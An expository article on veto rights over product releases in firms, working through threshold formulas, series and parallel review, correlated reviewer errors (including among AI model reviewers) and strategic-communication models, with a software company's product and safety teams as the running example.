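# Veto Power over Releases in Organisations with Several Teams

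## What it means to hold a veto over a release

A veto over a release is the right of a person or group in a firm to stop a proposed product from being released. The holder cannot order colleagues to release something different. In some industries, the law requires firms to have such a veto. In others, firms create one by choice, as several AI developers have, and usually give it to a team responsible for safety, quality or legal risk. The veto's effect on the firm's decisions depends heavily on arrangements such as who reviews first, who knows what and who can overrule whom.

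Take a software company with a product team, a safety team and a chief executive. The product team builds new versions of the company's service and asks to release them. The safety team examines each version and can block its release. If it does, the product team can appeal to the chief executive, who may release the version anyway.

### Five rights over a release

Ordinary talk about "having a say" in a release runs together five different rights:

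- **To propose.** The product team has this right. A version that it never puts forward never comes up for a decision.
- **To advise.** A customer-support manager who expects complaints may have a right to a hearing before the company decides. The company can listen to her and go ahead.
- **To block.** This is the veto, and the safety team has it.
- **To override a block.** Here that right is the chief executive's.
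- **To withdraw a product already released.** The company might give this to the safety team, or to the engineer on night duty who sees a fault spreading.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, give a reason to keep the first of these rights separate from the others. They divide a firm's decision process into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. Blocking and overriding both belong to ratification. Fama and Jensen argued that where decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive put ratification and monitoring in different hands from initiation and implementation. A product team that earns bonuses on launches and loses no money over later damage is a poor judge of its own candidate. In a small firm where one or two people own the business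 and hold all the knowledge that a decision needs, they expected the same people to propose and approve, because separating the two jobs would cost more than it saved. They based the argument on a comparison of organisational forms, from large corporations to partnerships and nonprofits. It supports separating proposing from approving but does not settle how strong the approver's right should be.

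A right to advise can be quite weak, as a case from Intel shows. The consultancy Bain & Company reports that Intel's embedded-products group struggled to settle its product roadmap because the managers of every product area wanted a say. The head of the group, Doug Davis, gave the decision to the strategic-planning manager and left the product managers with "input", which in RAPID, Bain's scheme for dividing up decisions, is a right to offer facts and opinions but not to veto. A manager who thought a product was a mistake could now say so but could not keep it off the roadmap. Some of the managers were unhappy and kept second-guessing the planner until Davis reinforced the new roles, after which decisions came faster. Bain uses RAPID with its clients, so its report of faster decisions deserves some caution.

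A veto also falls well short of full control. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the US federal rules on drug manufacture, requires every maker to have a quality control unit with "authority to approve or reject" drug products and their components, packaging and labels. The unit must also approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects a drug's purity or strength, but it can do no more than approve or reject. If it rejects a batch of tablets, nothing in the section lets it choose another medicine for the firm to sell instead.

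Job titles and role names are a poor guide to which right somebody has. RAPID includes a role called "agree", for people such as compliance executives who must sign off before a recommendation moves forward. In an article about the drug maker Wyeth, Bain & Company treats this role as a veto, provided that whoever uses it offers an alternative or takes the matter to the person who decides. In another article, Bain & Company gives a safety executive's sign-off as an example of the same role, but says that people in it cannot block a decision; the decider hears their dissent and then makes the choice. So a safety executive who is told that she must "agree" to a release would need to ask whether she can block it until her superior has reviewed the matter, or can only advise.

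Blocking a release and withdrawing one are also often both called a veto. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, call for an "institutional veto power" over military uses of AI research. This would be formal authority to halt the later use or distribution of research when a credible risk of weaponization emerges, and it would not cover inquiry or publication. Some of that authority is closer to withdrawing a release than to blocking one. The distinction matters because a withdrawal, unlike a block, has to undo a release. By then, customers may rely on the product and copies may be out of reach.

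Stop-work authority, common in construction and manufacturing safety programmes, is a different kind of power that lets employees refuse to work in hazardous conditions without fear of retaliation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a similar power for technical staff on a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Staff who suspect that further development of a model would bring extreme and imminent risks could halt it, and would then have to refer the matter up the chain of command. Such a halt is a provisional block that gives somebody more senior time to look.

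### What a human veto adds

Software companies also commonly run automatic tests on a release candidate and stop the release if it fails. A test applies a criterion that somebody wrote earlier, so it misses faults its author did not foresee and blocks candidates over harmless oddities that fail the criterion. A person with a veto can use judgement. She can take an unforeseen fault seriously, ask about an oddity and change her mind. However, her decision can also be affected by tiredness, flattery or worry about her next promotion, none of which affects a test.

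Some systems combine the two. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools and messages. A planning agent writes acceptance criteria, and no work starts until the human user approves the plan and its criteria. Critic agents later check the output against the criteria, and if they reject it, the agents that produced it try again. The user decides in advance what will count as good enough, whereas the safety team in the software company reviews a finished candidate and may object on grounds that nobody listed beforehand.

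### The status quo and the two mistakes

When the safety team blocks a candidate, customers keep the version they already have. A veto therefore preserves the status quo, whether or not it is worth preserving. The safety team might prefer a third version to either, but it has no right to order one, so it can only choose between the candidate and the current version.

Economists usually give the status quo a value of zero and measure other options against it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who choose among projects, and treats "no project" as project 0, with a known payoff of zero to both. This is fine as a convention, but in a real firm doing nothing can cause losses, and their size can be uncertain. For example, the old version may have a security hole that the new one closes.

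Suppose that every candidate is either harmful or harmless and that nobody can be certain which. The company can then err by releasing a harmful product (a false release) or by blocking a harmless one (a false block). If the product team keeps proposing the same candidates, a new veto can only turn releases into blocks, so it can prevent false releases and create false blocks but not the reverse. How often each happens depends on how good the reviewers are and, if there are several, on how the company arranges them.

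### The risk threshold

How sure must a team be that a candidate is harmless before it prefers to release? Let a harmless release gain B and a harmful one lose L, both counted from the status quo, and let p be the probability that the candidate is harmful. Releasing is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL,

while blocking is worth 0. Releasing is better when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and so

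p < B/(B + L).

The fraction on the right is the team's risk threshold. The team prefers to release when the probability of harm is below this threshold, and is indifferent when the two are equal. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Medicine has an older version of this formula. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the answer, which is to treat when that probability is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Both are measured against not treating, which is the doctor's status quo. In a software company, releasing corresponds to treating, and a harmless candidate corresponds to a patient who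 has the disease, because in both cases acting is beneficial. With L in place of H, the rule is to release when the probability that the candidate is harmless is above L/(B + L), or equivalently when the probability of harm is below B/(B + L).

Djulbegovic and colleagues also include the decision-maker's values in the formula, as a weight on the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Two patients with the same diagnosis who are offered the same drug can therefore rationally have different thresholds. They also warn against double counting, which happens in their clinical cases when the outcome a treatment should prevent also defines the disease. A safety team can make a similar mistake by raising its estimate of p because the harm would be severe, when L already accounts for that severity.

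Besides approving or blocking a release, a veto holder can often find out more first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor who could order another test. She withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once when it is above the upper one, and tests only when it is in between. Safety teams do the same when they block a release only until the releasing team has run a particular check.

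### Two teams that agree on the facts

In the software company example, one candidate in ten is harmful, and both teams know it. Both put the gain from a harmless release at B = 1. The product team puts the loss from a harmful release at 4, and the safety team puts it at 19. Neither team has specific information about the next candidate, so both put its probability of harm at 0.10.

| | Product team | Safety team |
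|---|---|---|
| Loss from a harmful release (L) | 4 | 19 |
| Risk threshold, 1/(1 + L) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average value of releasing at p = 0.10 | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 | 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.0 |
| Preferred decision | release | block |

The teams disagree about whether to release, but they have no factual dispute to settle. Suppose they expect the same damage from a harmful release, but the safety team gives it 4.75 times as much weight as the other team does. More testing might still bring them to the same decision, but only if it moved their shared estimate of the risk below 0.05, where both would release, or above 0.20, where both would block. If a study lowered the estimate from 0.10 to 0.07, they would still disagree.

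The same numbers determine how many false blocks each team would accept to avoid one false release. A false block loses the company a gain of 1, so the product team would accept up to four and the safety team up to nineteen. Releasing all of a hundred candidates produces ten false releases and no false blocks, which is worth 90 − 40 = 50 by the product team's reckoning and 90 − 190 = −100 by the safety team's. Blocking all of them produces ninety false blocks and is worth 0 to both teams.

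These results all assume that the status quo is worth 0. Suppose instead that the version now in use has a security hole that does 2 units of harm to the company on the same scale, and that the candidate closes it. Releasing at p = 0.10 is still worth −1.0 to the safety team, but blocking is now worth −2, so the team approves. Its threshold has risen from 0.05 to 3/20, or 0.15, though it dislikes harm as much as before. If it overlooked the hole and blocked out of habit, it would make things worse by its own standards.

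With the status quo back at 0, which team gets its way depends on how the company has organised the decision, and cannot be worked out from the numbers. The order of review determines whether the safety team sees a candidate early, when changes are easier, or just before launch. Rules on access to information determine whether the product team must hand over all its test results or can choose which to share. Reporting lines matter because a head of safety who reports to the head of product has to argue with the person who sets her pay. A dispute after a block follows an escalation path, which in this company ends with the chief executive.

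Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If a chief executive has the right to overrule any block but has no time to study release candidates and signs whatever the product team gives her, she has formal authority and the product team has real authority.

In their model, an uninformed boss approves the subordinate's project because it is good for her on average. The safety team is in the opposite position, because it values the average candidate at −1.0. If it learns nothing about individual candidates and follows its own threshold, it will block all of them, including the nine in ten that are harmless.

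## How the number and arrangement of vetoes change a firm's mistakes

A safety team that can tell harmful candidates from harmless ones, even roughly, does better than one that blocks everything. Suppose the team passes 90% of harmless candidates and 30% of harmful ones. If 10 of 100 candidates are harmful, the company releases 81 harmless ones and 3 harmful ones. The safety team counts a harmless release as a gain of 1 and a harmful one as a loss of 19, so it values these releases at 81 − 3 × 19 = 24, or 0.24 per candidate, compared with 0 for blocking everything. The product team, which counts a harmful release as a loss of 4, values them at 0.69 per candidate, up from 0.5 without review. Three harmful candidates still get through, so the company might consider giving a second team a veto.

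### Review in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes, and their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees. In what they call a hierarchy, or review in series, a project moves up from one reviewer to the next and goes ahead only if all of them approve, so every reviewer has a veto. In a polyarchy, or review in parallel, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and a single approval is enough, so nobody has a veto. All the reviewers want the same outcome and differ only in what they notice. The word "hierarchy" can mislead, because the person at the top never sees a project that somebody below has blocked, and so cannot override the rejection.

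Let p be the probability that one reviewer passes a candidate of a given kind. If n reviewers judge independently, the company releases the candidate with probability

pⁿ in series, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in parallel.

In parallel, a candidate fails only when all n reviewers reject it, which gives the second formula. In the running example, p is 0.9 for harmless candidates and 0.3 for harmful ones. The average value per candidate is 0.9 times the share of harmless candidates released, minus 0.1L times the share of harmful ones released.

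| | One reviewer | Two in series | Two in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless candidates released | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Harmful candidates released | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| Value to the product team (L = 4) | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| Value to the safety team (L = 19) | 0.240 | 0.558 | −0.078 |

The company's choice of arrangement makes almost no difference to the product team. For the safety team, a second veto more than doubles the value of the process, and parallel review is worse than releasing nothing.

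Per hundred candidates, the second veto stops 2.1 harmful releases and blocks 8.1 harmless ones, or about 3.9 false blocks for each false release it prevents. That is just under the product team's limit of four, so the team is nearly indifferent to adding the veto. Adding the second reviewer in parallel instead lets through 8.1 more harmless candidates and 2.1 more harmful ones. The figures match because the second reviewer lowers the probability of release by p(1 − p) in series and raises it by the same amount in parallel. All three arrangements are therefore worth the same when L is about 3.9. Parallel review is best below that value, and series review is best above it.

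An appeal can turn the safety team's veto into parallel review, where one approval out of two is enough for release. Suppose the product team appeals every block, and the chief executive examines each blocked candidate as carefully as the safety team did but gives no weight to the block. Then 51% of harmful candidates are released. A chief executive who treated the block as evidence of harm would do better.

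### How many vetoes are worth having

Each veto added in series causes about three times as many false blocks per false release prevented as the one before: 1.3 for the first reviewer, 3.9 for the second, 11.6 for the third and 34.7 for the fourth. The ratio triples because harmless candidates survive a round of review three times as often as harmful ones, which leaves fewer harmful candidates to catch. With three vetoes, the process is worth 0.605 to the safety team and 0.645 to the product team. The safety team would stop at three vetoes and the product team at two, even though the calculation leaves out the reviewers' time.

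Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for the best number of levels. They describe the stream of projects by β, the average loss from bad projects divided by the average gain from good ones if all of them went ahead. Here β = 0.1L/0.9, or L/9. Without review costs, the best number of reviewers in series is

ln(β × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁/p₂),

where p₁ is the pass rate for good projects and p₂ the pass rate for bad ones. This gives about 1.5 for the product team and 2.9 for the safety team, which have to be rounded to whole people. Sah and Stiglitz call a stream "high quality" if β is below 1 and "low quality" if it is above 1. The company's candidates have a β of 0.44 by the product team's reckoning and 2.11 by the safety team's, so the same candidates are high quality to one team and low quality to the other.

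The share of candidates that are harmful also matters. If twenty in a hundred were harmful instead of ten, the second veto would cause only 1.7 false blocks for each false release prevented and would raise the value to the product team from 0.480 to 0.576. So a company whose products have become riskier has a reason to add a veto even if nobody's attitude to harm has changed. It could also improve its existing reviewer. A single reviewer who passed 15% of harmful candidates instead of 30%, and still passed 90% of harmless ones, would give the safety team a value of 0.525, nearly as much as two vetoes do.

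Reviewers' time also has a price. In a committee where all n members examine every candidate, the company pays for n reviews each time. Review in series stops at the first rejection and review in parallel stops at the first approval, so the expected numbers of reviews are

(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) in series, and [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p in parallel.

In the running example with two reviewers, each candidate needs an average of 1.84 reviews in series, where both must approve, and 1.16 in parallel, where one approval is enough. Series review needs more because most candidates are harmless and pass the first reviewer, so they go on to the second. For the product team, the second veto adds 0.003 in value but requires an average of 0.84 more reviews per candidate, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 0.4% of the gain from a harmless release. The safety team would still want the second veto if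 a review cost 38% of that gain.

Delay can change the ranking again. Sah and Stiglitz consider a delay cost for each accepted project, proportional to the length of its chain of reviews. This cost is highest in series review, where an accepted project has been through every reviewer in turn, and lowest in a committee whose members work at the same time. A firm in a patent race might therefore pay for the committee's extra reviews to get its answer sooner, though the two arrangements make the same mistakes if the committee requires unanimity.

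All these calculations assume that each reviewer's pass rates stay the same under every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz justify this assumption for a reviewer who receives either a favourable or an unfavourable signal about a project. The probability of a favourable signal is at least one half if the project is good and at most one half if it is bad. If at least one of these probabilities differs from one half, she does better by following her signal than by voting against it, whatever rule the committee uses. Sah and Stiglitz do not compare following the signal with ignoring it, and strategic voters sometimes ignore theirs.

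### Between a single approval and unanimity

A company could also release a candidate when at least k out of n reviewers approve. With independent reviewers, the probability of this is the sum, for j from k to n, of

C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Setting k = n gives review in series and k = 1 gives review in parallel. For any k below n, one dissenter cannot stop a release, so nobody has a veto.

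Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, treated the whole range of structures between the two extremes, including how reliability changes as a firm adds people. They proved results on how to build structures that are as reliable as possible. A firm can mix the two forms, for example by sending a candidate that a first pair of reviewers has blocked to a fresh pair, and releasing it if both members of either pair approve. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, note that such intermediate forms reach combinations of errors that neither pure form can, but need more decision-makers. The running example shows how many more, if all committee members review every candidate:

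| | Harmless released | Harmful released | Value to product team | Value to safety team | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in series | 72.9% | 2.7% | 0.645 | 0.605 | 2.58 |
| Two approvals out of three | 97.2% | 21.6% | 0.788 | 0.464 | 3 |
| Two in series, fresh pair after a block | 96.4% | 17.2% | 0.799 | 0.541 | 2.28 |
| Four approvals out of five | 91.9% | 3.1% | 0.814 | 0.768 | 5 |

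Both teams prefer requiring four approvals out of five to any number of vetoes in series, because a harmful candidate rarely gets four approvals and a single mistaken objection doesn't block a harmless one. Compared with three vetoes, this arrangement needs 2.4 more reviews per candidate and raises the value to the safety team by 0.163, so the extra reviews are worthwhile if each one reduces value by less than about 0.067. The fresh pair is a compromise that needs fewer reviews. Compared with two vetoes in series, it slightly lowers the value to the safety team, from 0.558 to 0.541, and raises the value to the product team from 0.693 to 0.799, while adding less than half a review per candidate.

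In theory, a firm could stop making mistakes altogether if it had infinitely many reviewers. Sah (1991) compares this with the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, under which unreliable components can form a completely reliable system if there are enough of them in a suitable arrangement. He points out that complete reliability requires an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

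A reviewer in these models may stand for a whole team with its own way of reaching a verdict. In *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, Böttcher and Kernell (2021) proved that if all voters are equally able and each is right more than half the time, one direct majority vote is more accurate than a majority of group majorities. The difference can be small. If nine people are each right 80% of the time, a direct vote is right 98.0% of the time and a vote among three groups of three 97.0%. They also found that layered voting often does better when turnout and ability vary together from group to group.

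### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. It implies that the second reviewer catches 70% of the harmful candidates the first missed, just as she catches 70% of harmful candidates in general. But the first reviewer probably missed them because their faults are hard to see. The two may also have the same training, rely on the same test report, or talk to each other before they decide.

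Suppose the second reviewer copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. In series, a harmless candidate now passes with probability 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855, and a harmful one with probability 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195. The value at L = 19 falls from 0.558 to 0.399, halfway to the 0.240 that one reviewer achieves, because the company in effect has only one reviewer whenever the second copies the first. The product team's value barely changes, from 0.693 to 0.692.

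Copying and shared blind spots can produce identical review records. If both reviewers rely on the same unreliable test half the time and judge independently otherwise, they also pass 19.5% of harmful candidates between them. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would reduce that figure to 9% if the cause were copying, but would not change it if the cause were the shared test. Blind review, in which reviewers commit to a verdict before they see anyone else's, also preserves their private judgements, so a firm can later find out how often they agree without influencing each other. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) identifies a similar two-reviewer case in a theoretical model of people and AI systems reviewing work together. Wang, who works for a company, CataX AI, tested the argument in simulations, which show that the two cases can be hard to tell apart but not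 how common either is in practice.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among AI reviewers. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject items whose correct answers they already knew:

- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that might or might not support it
- 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error
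- 357 computer programs, 157 of which had a change that made them fail an official test
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model judged every item once at a setting that minimises randomness and three times at a more random setting, for a total of 174,384 votes. Li and Hai used how often each pair of models voted alike to estimate the correlation between the two models' underlying judgements, separately for good and bad items. A correlation of 0 means the two models judge independently, and 1 means their judgements always move together.

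Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. For pairs of models from different families whose parameters are public, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If the software company's two reviewers had correlations like these and kept their individual pass rates, the company would release about 84% of harmless candidates and 17% of harmful ones under two vetoes. That is worth about 0.43 to the safety team, close to the result with half-time copying. A second reviewer from another family would still help, but much less than the formula for independent reviewers implies.

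Correlation also limits how accurate even a very large committee can be. In Li and Hai's simplest model, each reviewer is right with probability a, and the reviewers' judgements have correlation ρ. As the number of reviewers grows without limit, the probability that a majority vote is wrong approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this is about 14%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. Under a different rule, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a divided vote. This happens in their model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, because if one reviewer wrongly approves a bad item, the others then tend to approve it too.

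They also tested whether measured correlations help in choosing k, the number of approvals required. They estimated each model's pass rates and the correlations on half of the items, chose k, and measured the losses on the other half. The loss was the share of good items rejected plus a weight times the share of bad items accepted, with weights from 0.25 to 4. On a scale multiplied by 100, simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing k to suit the weight, but treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Including the correlations changed the choice of k in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from matching k to the relative weight of the two mistakes.

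Li and Hai's experiment identifies shared errors on four benchmarks with known answers, whereas a release review usually has no answer key. The models also could not run further tests or question whoever wrote the program. Li and Hai's estimates leave out pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because that model's votes provide too little information about correlation. Li and Hai call a false release a type I error, a label that Sah and Stiglitz's older work uses for a false block.

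### Combining people and machines

If people tend to make the same mistakes, a machine may be a more useful second reviewer than another person. In the hybrid confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues, a person and a machine judge a case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves every final decision, but neither person has a veto, because the machine and the other person can outvote them.

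Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the machine is. With independent judgements, the tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh,

and it needs on average 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)] human judgements. If both are right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time with 1.32 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only to break a tie, is equally accurate but needs 2.32. If the machine is better than the people, the tree also beats the human vote on accuracy.

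Berger and colleagues tried the tree on six existing datasets. Two covered skin cancer diagnoses, two covered geopolitical forecasts, one covered deepfake videos, and one covered predictions of criminal rearrest. The datasets had 52 to 1,000 cases and 111 to 500 human judges. The researchers combined recorded human judgements with a machine's in every possible order and checked the results against the known answers. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets, with margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one set of skin images. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

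In all six datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. A firm that cared only about accuracy would have done better without the people. Berger and colleagues give other reasons to keep them, including legal accountability, public trust and the chance that a machine will fail in unexpected ways. Their reanalysis cannot test how much people protect against such failures, and does not show how judges would behave if they knew a machine was checking them.

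Changing the machine's cut-off for a positive verdict changes the mix of false releases and false blocks. In a release review, if the machine never approved, both people would have to approve, as in series review, and if it always approved, either person's approval would be enough, as in parallel review. Cut-offs between these extremes give intermediate mixes of the two mistakes. The headline results use the cut-off that maximised accuracy, which counts both mistakes as equally bad, whereas the safety team would choose a stricter one.

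### Evidence from organisations

Formulas and datasets of separate judgements leave out much of what happens when a real organisation adds a reviewer. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank required a risk manager's approval for loans that looked risky on recorded information, such as the applicant's credit data, and it changed the cut-off for this review during the period. Berg compared loans on either side of the cut-off, and also compared loans affected by the change with unaffected loans. Involving a risk manager reduced default rates by more than half.

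Because applicants near the cut-off were much alike, this is good evidence that the extra approval itself lowered defaults, but how it did so is unclear. Risk managers may have turned down bad loans, or loan officers may have prepared their cases more carefully because somebody would check them. The default rate also does not measure false blocks, because nobody can observe whether a refused loan would have been repaid. In the running example, adding a second veto cuts the harmful share of released candidates by two thirds, from 3.6% to 1.2%, but leaves the product team hardly better off. A large fall in defaults could therefore come with a large gain for the bank or almost none.

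Researchers can observe both mistakes in investment funds, because a share that a fund passes over still has a price the next year. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) used more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. He coded each fund's decision structure from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar, and estimated how often the fund bought shares it should have avoided and missed shares it should have bought. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer shares, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts. But the funds chose their own structures, and cautious managers may both prefer unanimity and buy less, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference the decision rule caused.

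Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied the same reasoning to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier work on public administration had recommended making agencies reliable through redundancy, meaning spare units that can do the job if one fails. Heimann argued that the effect of redundancy depends on how the units are arranged and on which failure the agency most wants to avoid. Approvals in series make NASA less likely to launch an unsafe shuttle but more likely to hold back a safe one, and approvals in parallel do the opposite. The study illustrates this trade-off at one agency, but it cannot separate the effect of NASA's structure from the effects of its budgets and launch schedule, which were also under pressure.

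## Vetoes when the teams know different things

In Sah and Stiglitz's models, every reviewer reports what she sees. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) point out in *Accept or Reject?* that these models do not consider how reports change when reviewers have different aims. In the software company, the product team built the candidate, knows the most about it and usually wants to release it. The safety team can block the release, but much of what it knows comes from the product team.

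### Advice from a biased expert

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a biased expert can convey through cheap talk, meaning messages that bring the sender no loss in themselves and that the listener cannot check. Its main example needs a decision with many possible values, so suppose the company must choose how many customers get a new version first. The best number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 thousand, and only the product team knows it. The safety team wants that number, while the product team wants 10 thousand more. Each team's loss is the square of the gap between the number it wants and the number it gets.

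If the safety team believed the product team's figure, the product team would add 10 thousand to it. If the safety team then subtracted 10 thousand, the product team would add 20 thousand. The safety team therefore can't trust an exact figure, though it can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the product team reports only "low" when the best number is below 30 thousand and "high" when it is above. The safety team then picks the middle of the range, which is 15 thousand after "low" and 65 thousand after "high". When the best number is exactly 30 thousand, the product team wants 40 thousand, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers the result of saying "low" when the best number is below 30 thousand and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 10 thousand, at most two such messages can be credible.

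The safety team's average squared error is 308, in squared thousands, compared with 833 if it picked 50 thousand without listening. If it let the product team decide, the number would always be 10 thousand too high, so the squared error would be only 100. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that handing over the decision works better than asking for advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

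### How a proposer shades its proposals

The safety team could also let the product team propose a number, while keeping the right to reject it. This seems safer than full delegation, but a product team that expects a veto changes what it proposes.

Suppose 40 thousand customers already have the version, and nobody else gets it if the safety team rejects the proposal. If the best number is 45, the product team would like 55. If it always proposed its favourite number, the safety team could subtract 10, work out that the best number was 45, and block the proposal, because 40 is closer to 45 than 55 is. The product team therefore has to hide the best number. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, derived the equilibrium that conveys the most information. With these numbers, in thousands, it is:

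| Best number | Product team's proposal |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | 10 above the best number |
| 30 to 40 | 40, the status quo |
| 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 60 to 70 | 80 |
| Above 70 | 10 above the best number |

The safety team can infer from a proposal of 60 only that the best number is between 40 and 60. The average of that range is 50, which is as far from the status quo as from the proposal, so the safety team is just willing to accept. It also accepts every other proposal, so it never uses its veto. But the veto has made the proposals less informative, and they are still 10 thousand too high on average. The average squared error is 113, so the safety team would do better without its veto.

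Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates Dessein's exact condition. Put the best decision on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let b be the proposer's constant upward bias and p₀ the status quo. Full delegation is better for the veto holder if

b ≤ (1 − p₀)/3.

If the bias b is above the limit, keeping the veto is better, provided the veto holder is not too averse to risk. In the example, p₀ is 0.4, so the limit is 20 thousand. The product team's bias is 10 thousand.

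Lubensky and Schmidbauer strengthened Dessein's result by proving that no other equilibrium with a veto conveys more information than the one he used. They also found one that conveys less but is better for the veto holder. In the example, the product team would propose 90 whenever the best number was above 80, and the safety team's average error would be exactly 100, the same as under full delegation. How much a team loses by keeping a veto therefore depends partly on what the two teams expect of each other.

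### When keeping the veto helps

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if the veto deters the proposer from carrying out low-quality projects and such projects are likely enough.

Some economists attributed the disagreement to Marino's status quo, which is more favourable to a veto. Lubensky and Schmidbauer showed that the probabilities matter more, and that a veto can be the better choice even with Dessein's status quo. In the example, the veto helps when the best number is between 30 and 40 thousand, because the product team then leaves the number at 40 thousand instead of asking for up to 50 thousand. That range has a 10% chance when all values are equally likely. If its chance rose above 25%, with the values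 outside it still equally likely, the safety team would do better to keep its veto. A veto is more useful in a firm whose product team often wants to expand when it should not than in one whose product team is usually right to expand.

Changing the default, meaning what happens after a veto, can also help. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, proved that a decision-maker who chooses the default can achieve the best outcome available to her without paying the proposer for particular decisions. In the example, the best default is 90 thousand. The product team gets its favourite number up to 90, and the safety team rejects anything higher. The veto therefore works as a cap, and the safety team has almost no say below it. When the best number is 50, for example, the safety team accepts a proposal of 60 because rejecting it would mean 90. The average squared error falls to 87.

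In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei (2022) studied a proposer whose preferences do not depend on the facts. In one example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, adopt an aggressive one or keep the status quo. The mild policy is right in one of two equally likely situations, and the aggressive policy is right in the other. The right policy is worth 1 to the policy maker, the wrong one −3 and the status quo 0. Her adviser, who is the proposer, knows which situation holds but always values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and the status quo at 0.

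The policy maker can still get him to tell the truth by promising to approve the mild policy every time and the aggressive one half the time. Either proposal is then worth 1 to the adviser, so he has no reason to mislead her, and she gets 0.75 on average. Hu and Lei proved that this kind of veto, used with a set probability, is the best arrangement in a wide class of cases. The published version of the result requires the decision-maker to be more risk-averse than the proposer when they compare options other than the status quo.

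The arrangement is fragile in this example. If the adviser valued the aggressive policy at 2.1 instead of 2, he would always propose it and the policy maker would get −0.5. At 1.9 he would always propose the mild policy and she would get −1. She must also keep her promise to reject half of the aggressive proposals, even though she knows they are right. A safety team that followed this rule would have to toss a coin to decide whether to block releases it believed were harmless.

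### Releases that could do great harm

Dessein's case for delegation assumes that the product team never overshoots by more than a known amount. In the example, the loss from delegation is at most 100, whatever the facts. A release with a small chance of enormous damage violates that assumption. Mylovanov's remedy is also unsuitable for such a release, because it needs a default close to the proposer's favourite outcome. For a dangerous product, that default would mean a wide release whenever the safety team objected.

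Garfagnini and colleagues' model is closer to such a decision, because the only choices are to accept or reject and there is no limit on the loss a bad project can cause. If the decision-maker has no evidence of her own and the adviser's bias is small enough, asking for advice and delegating the decision lead to the same result. Above a certain level of bias, advice is uninformative, and delegating is worse than rejecting everything if she would reject without advice.

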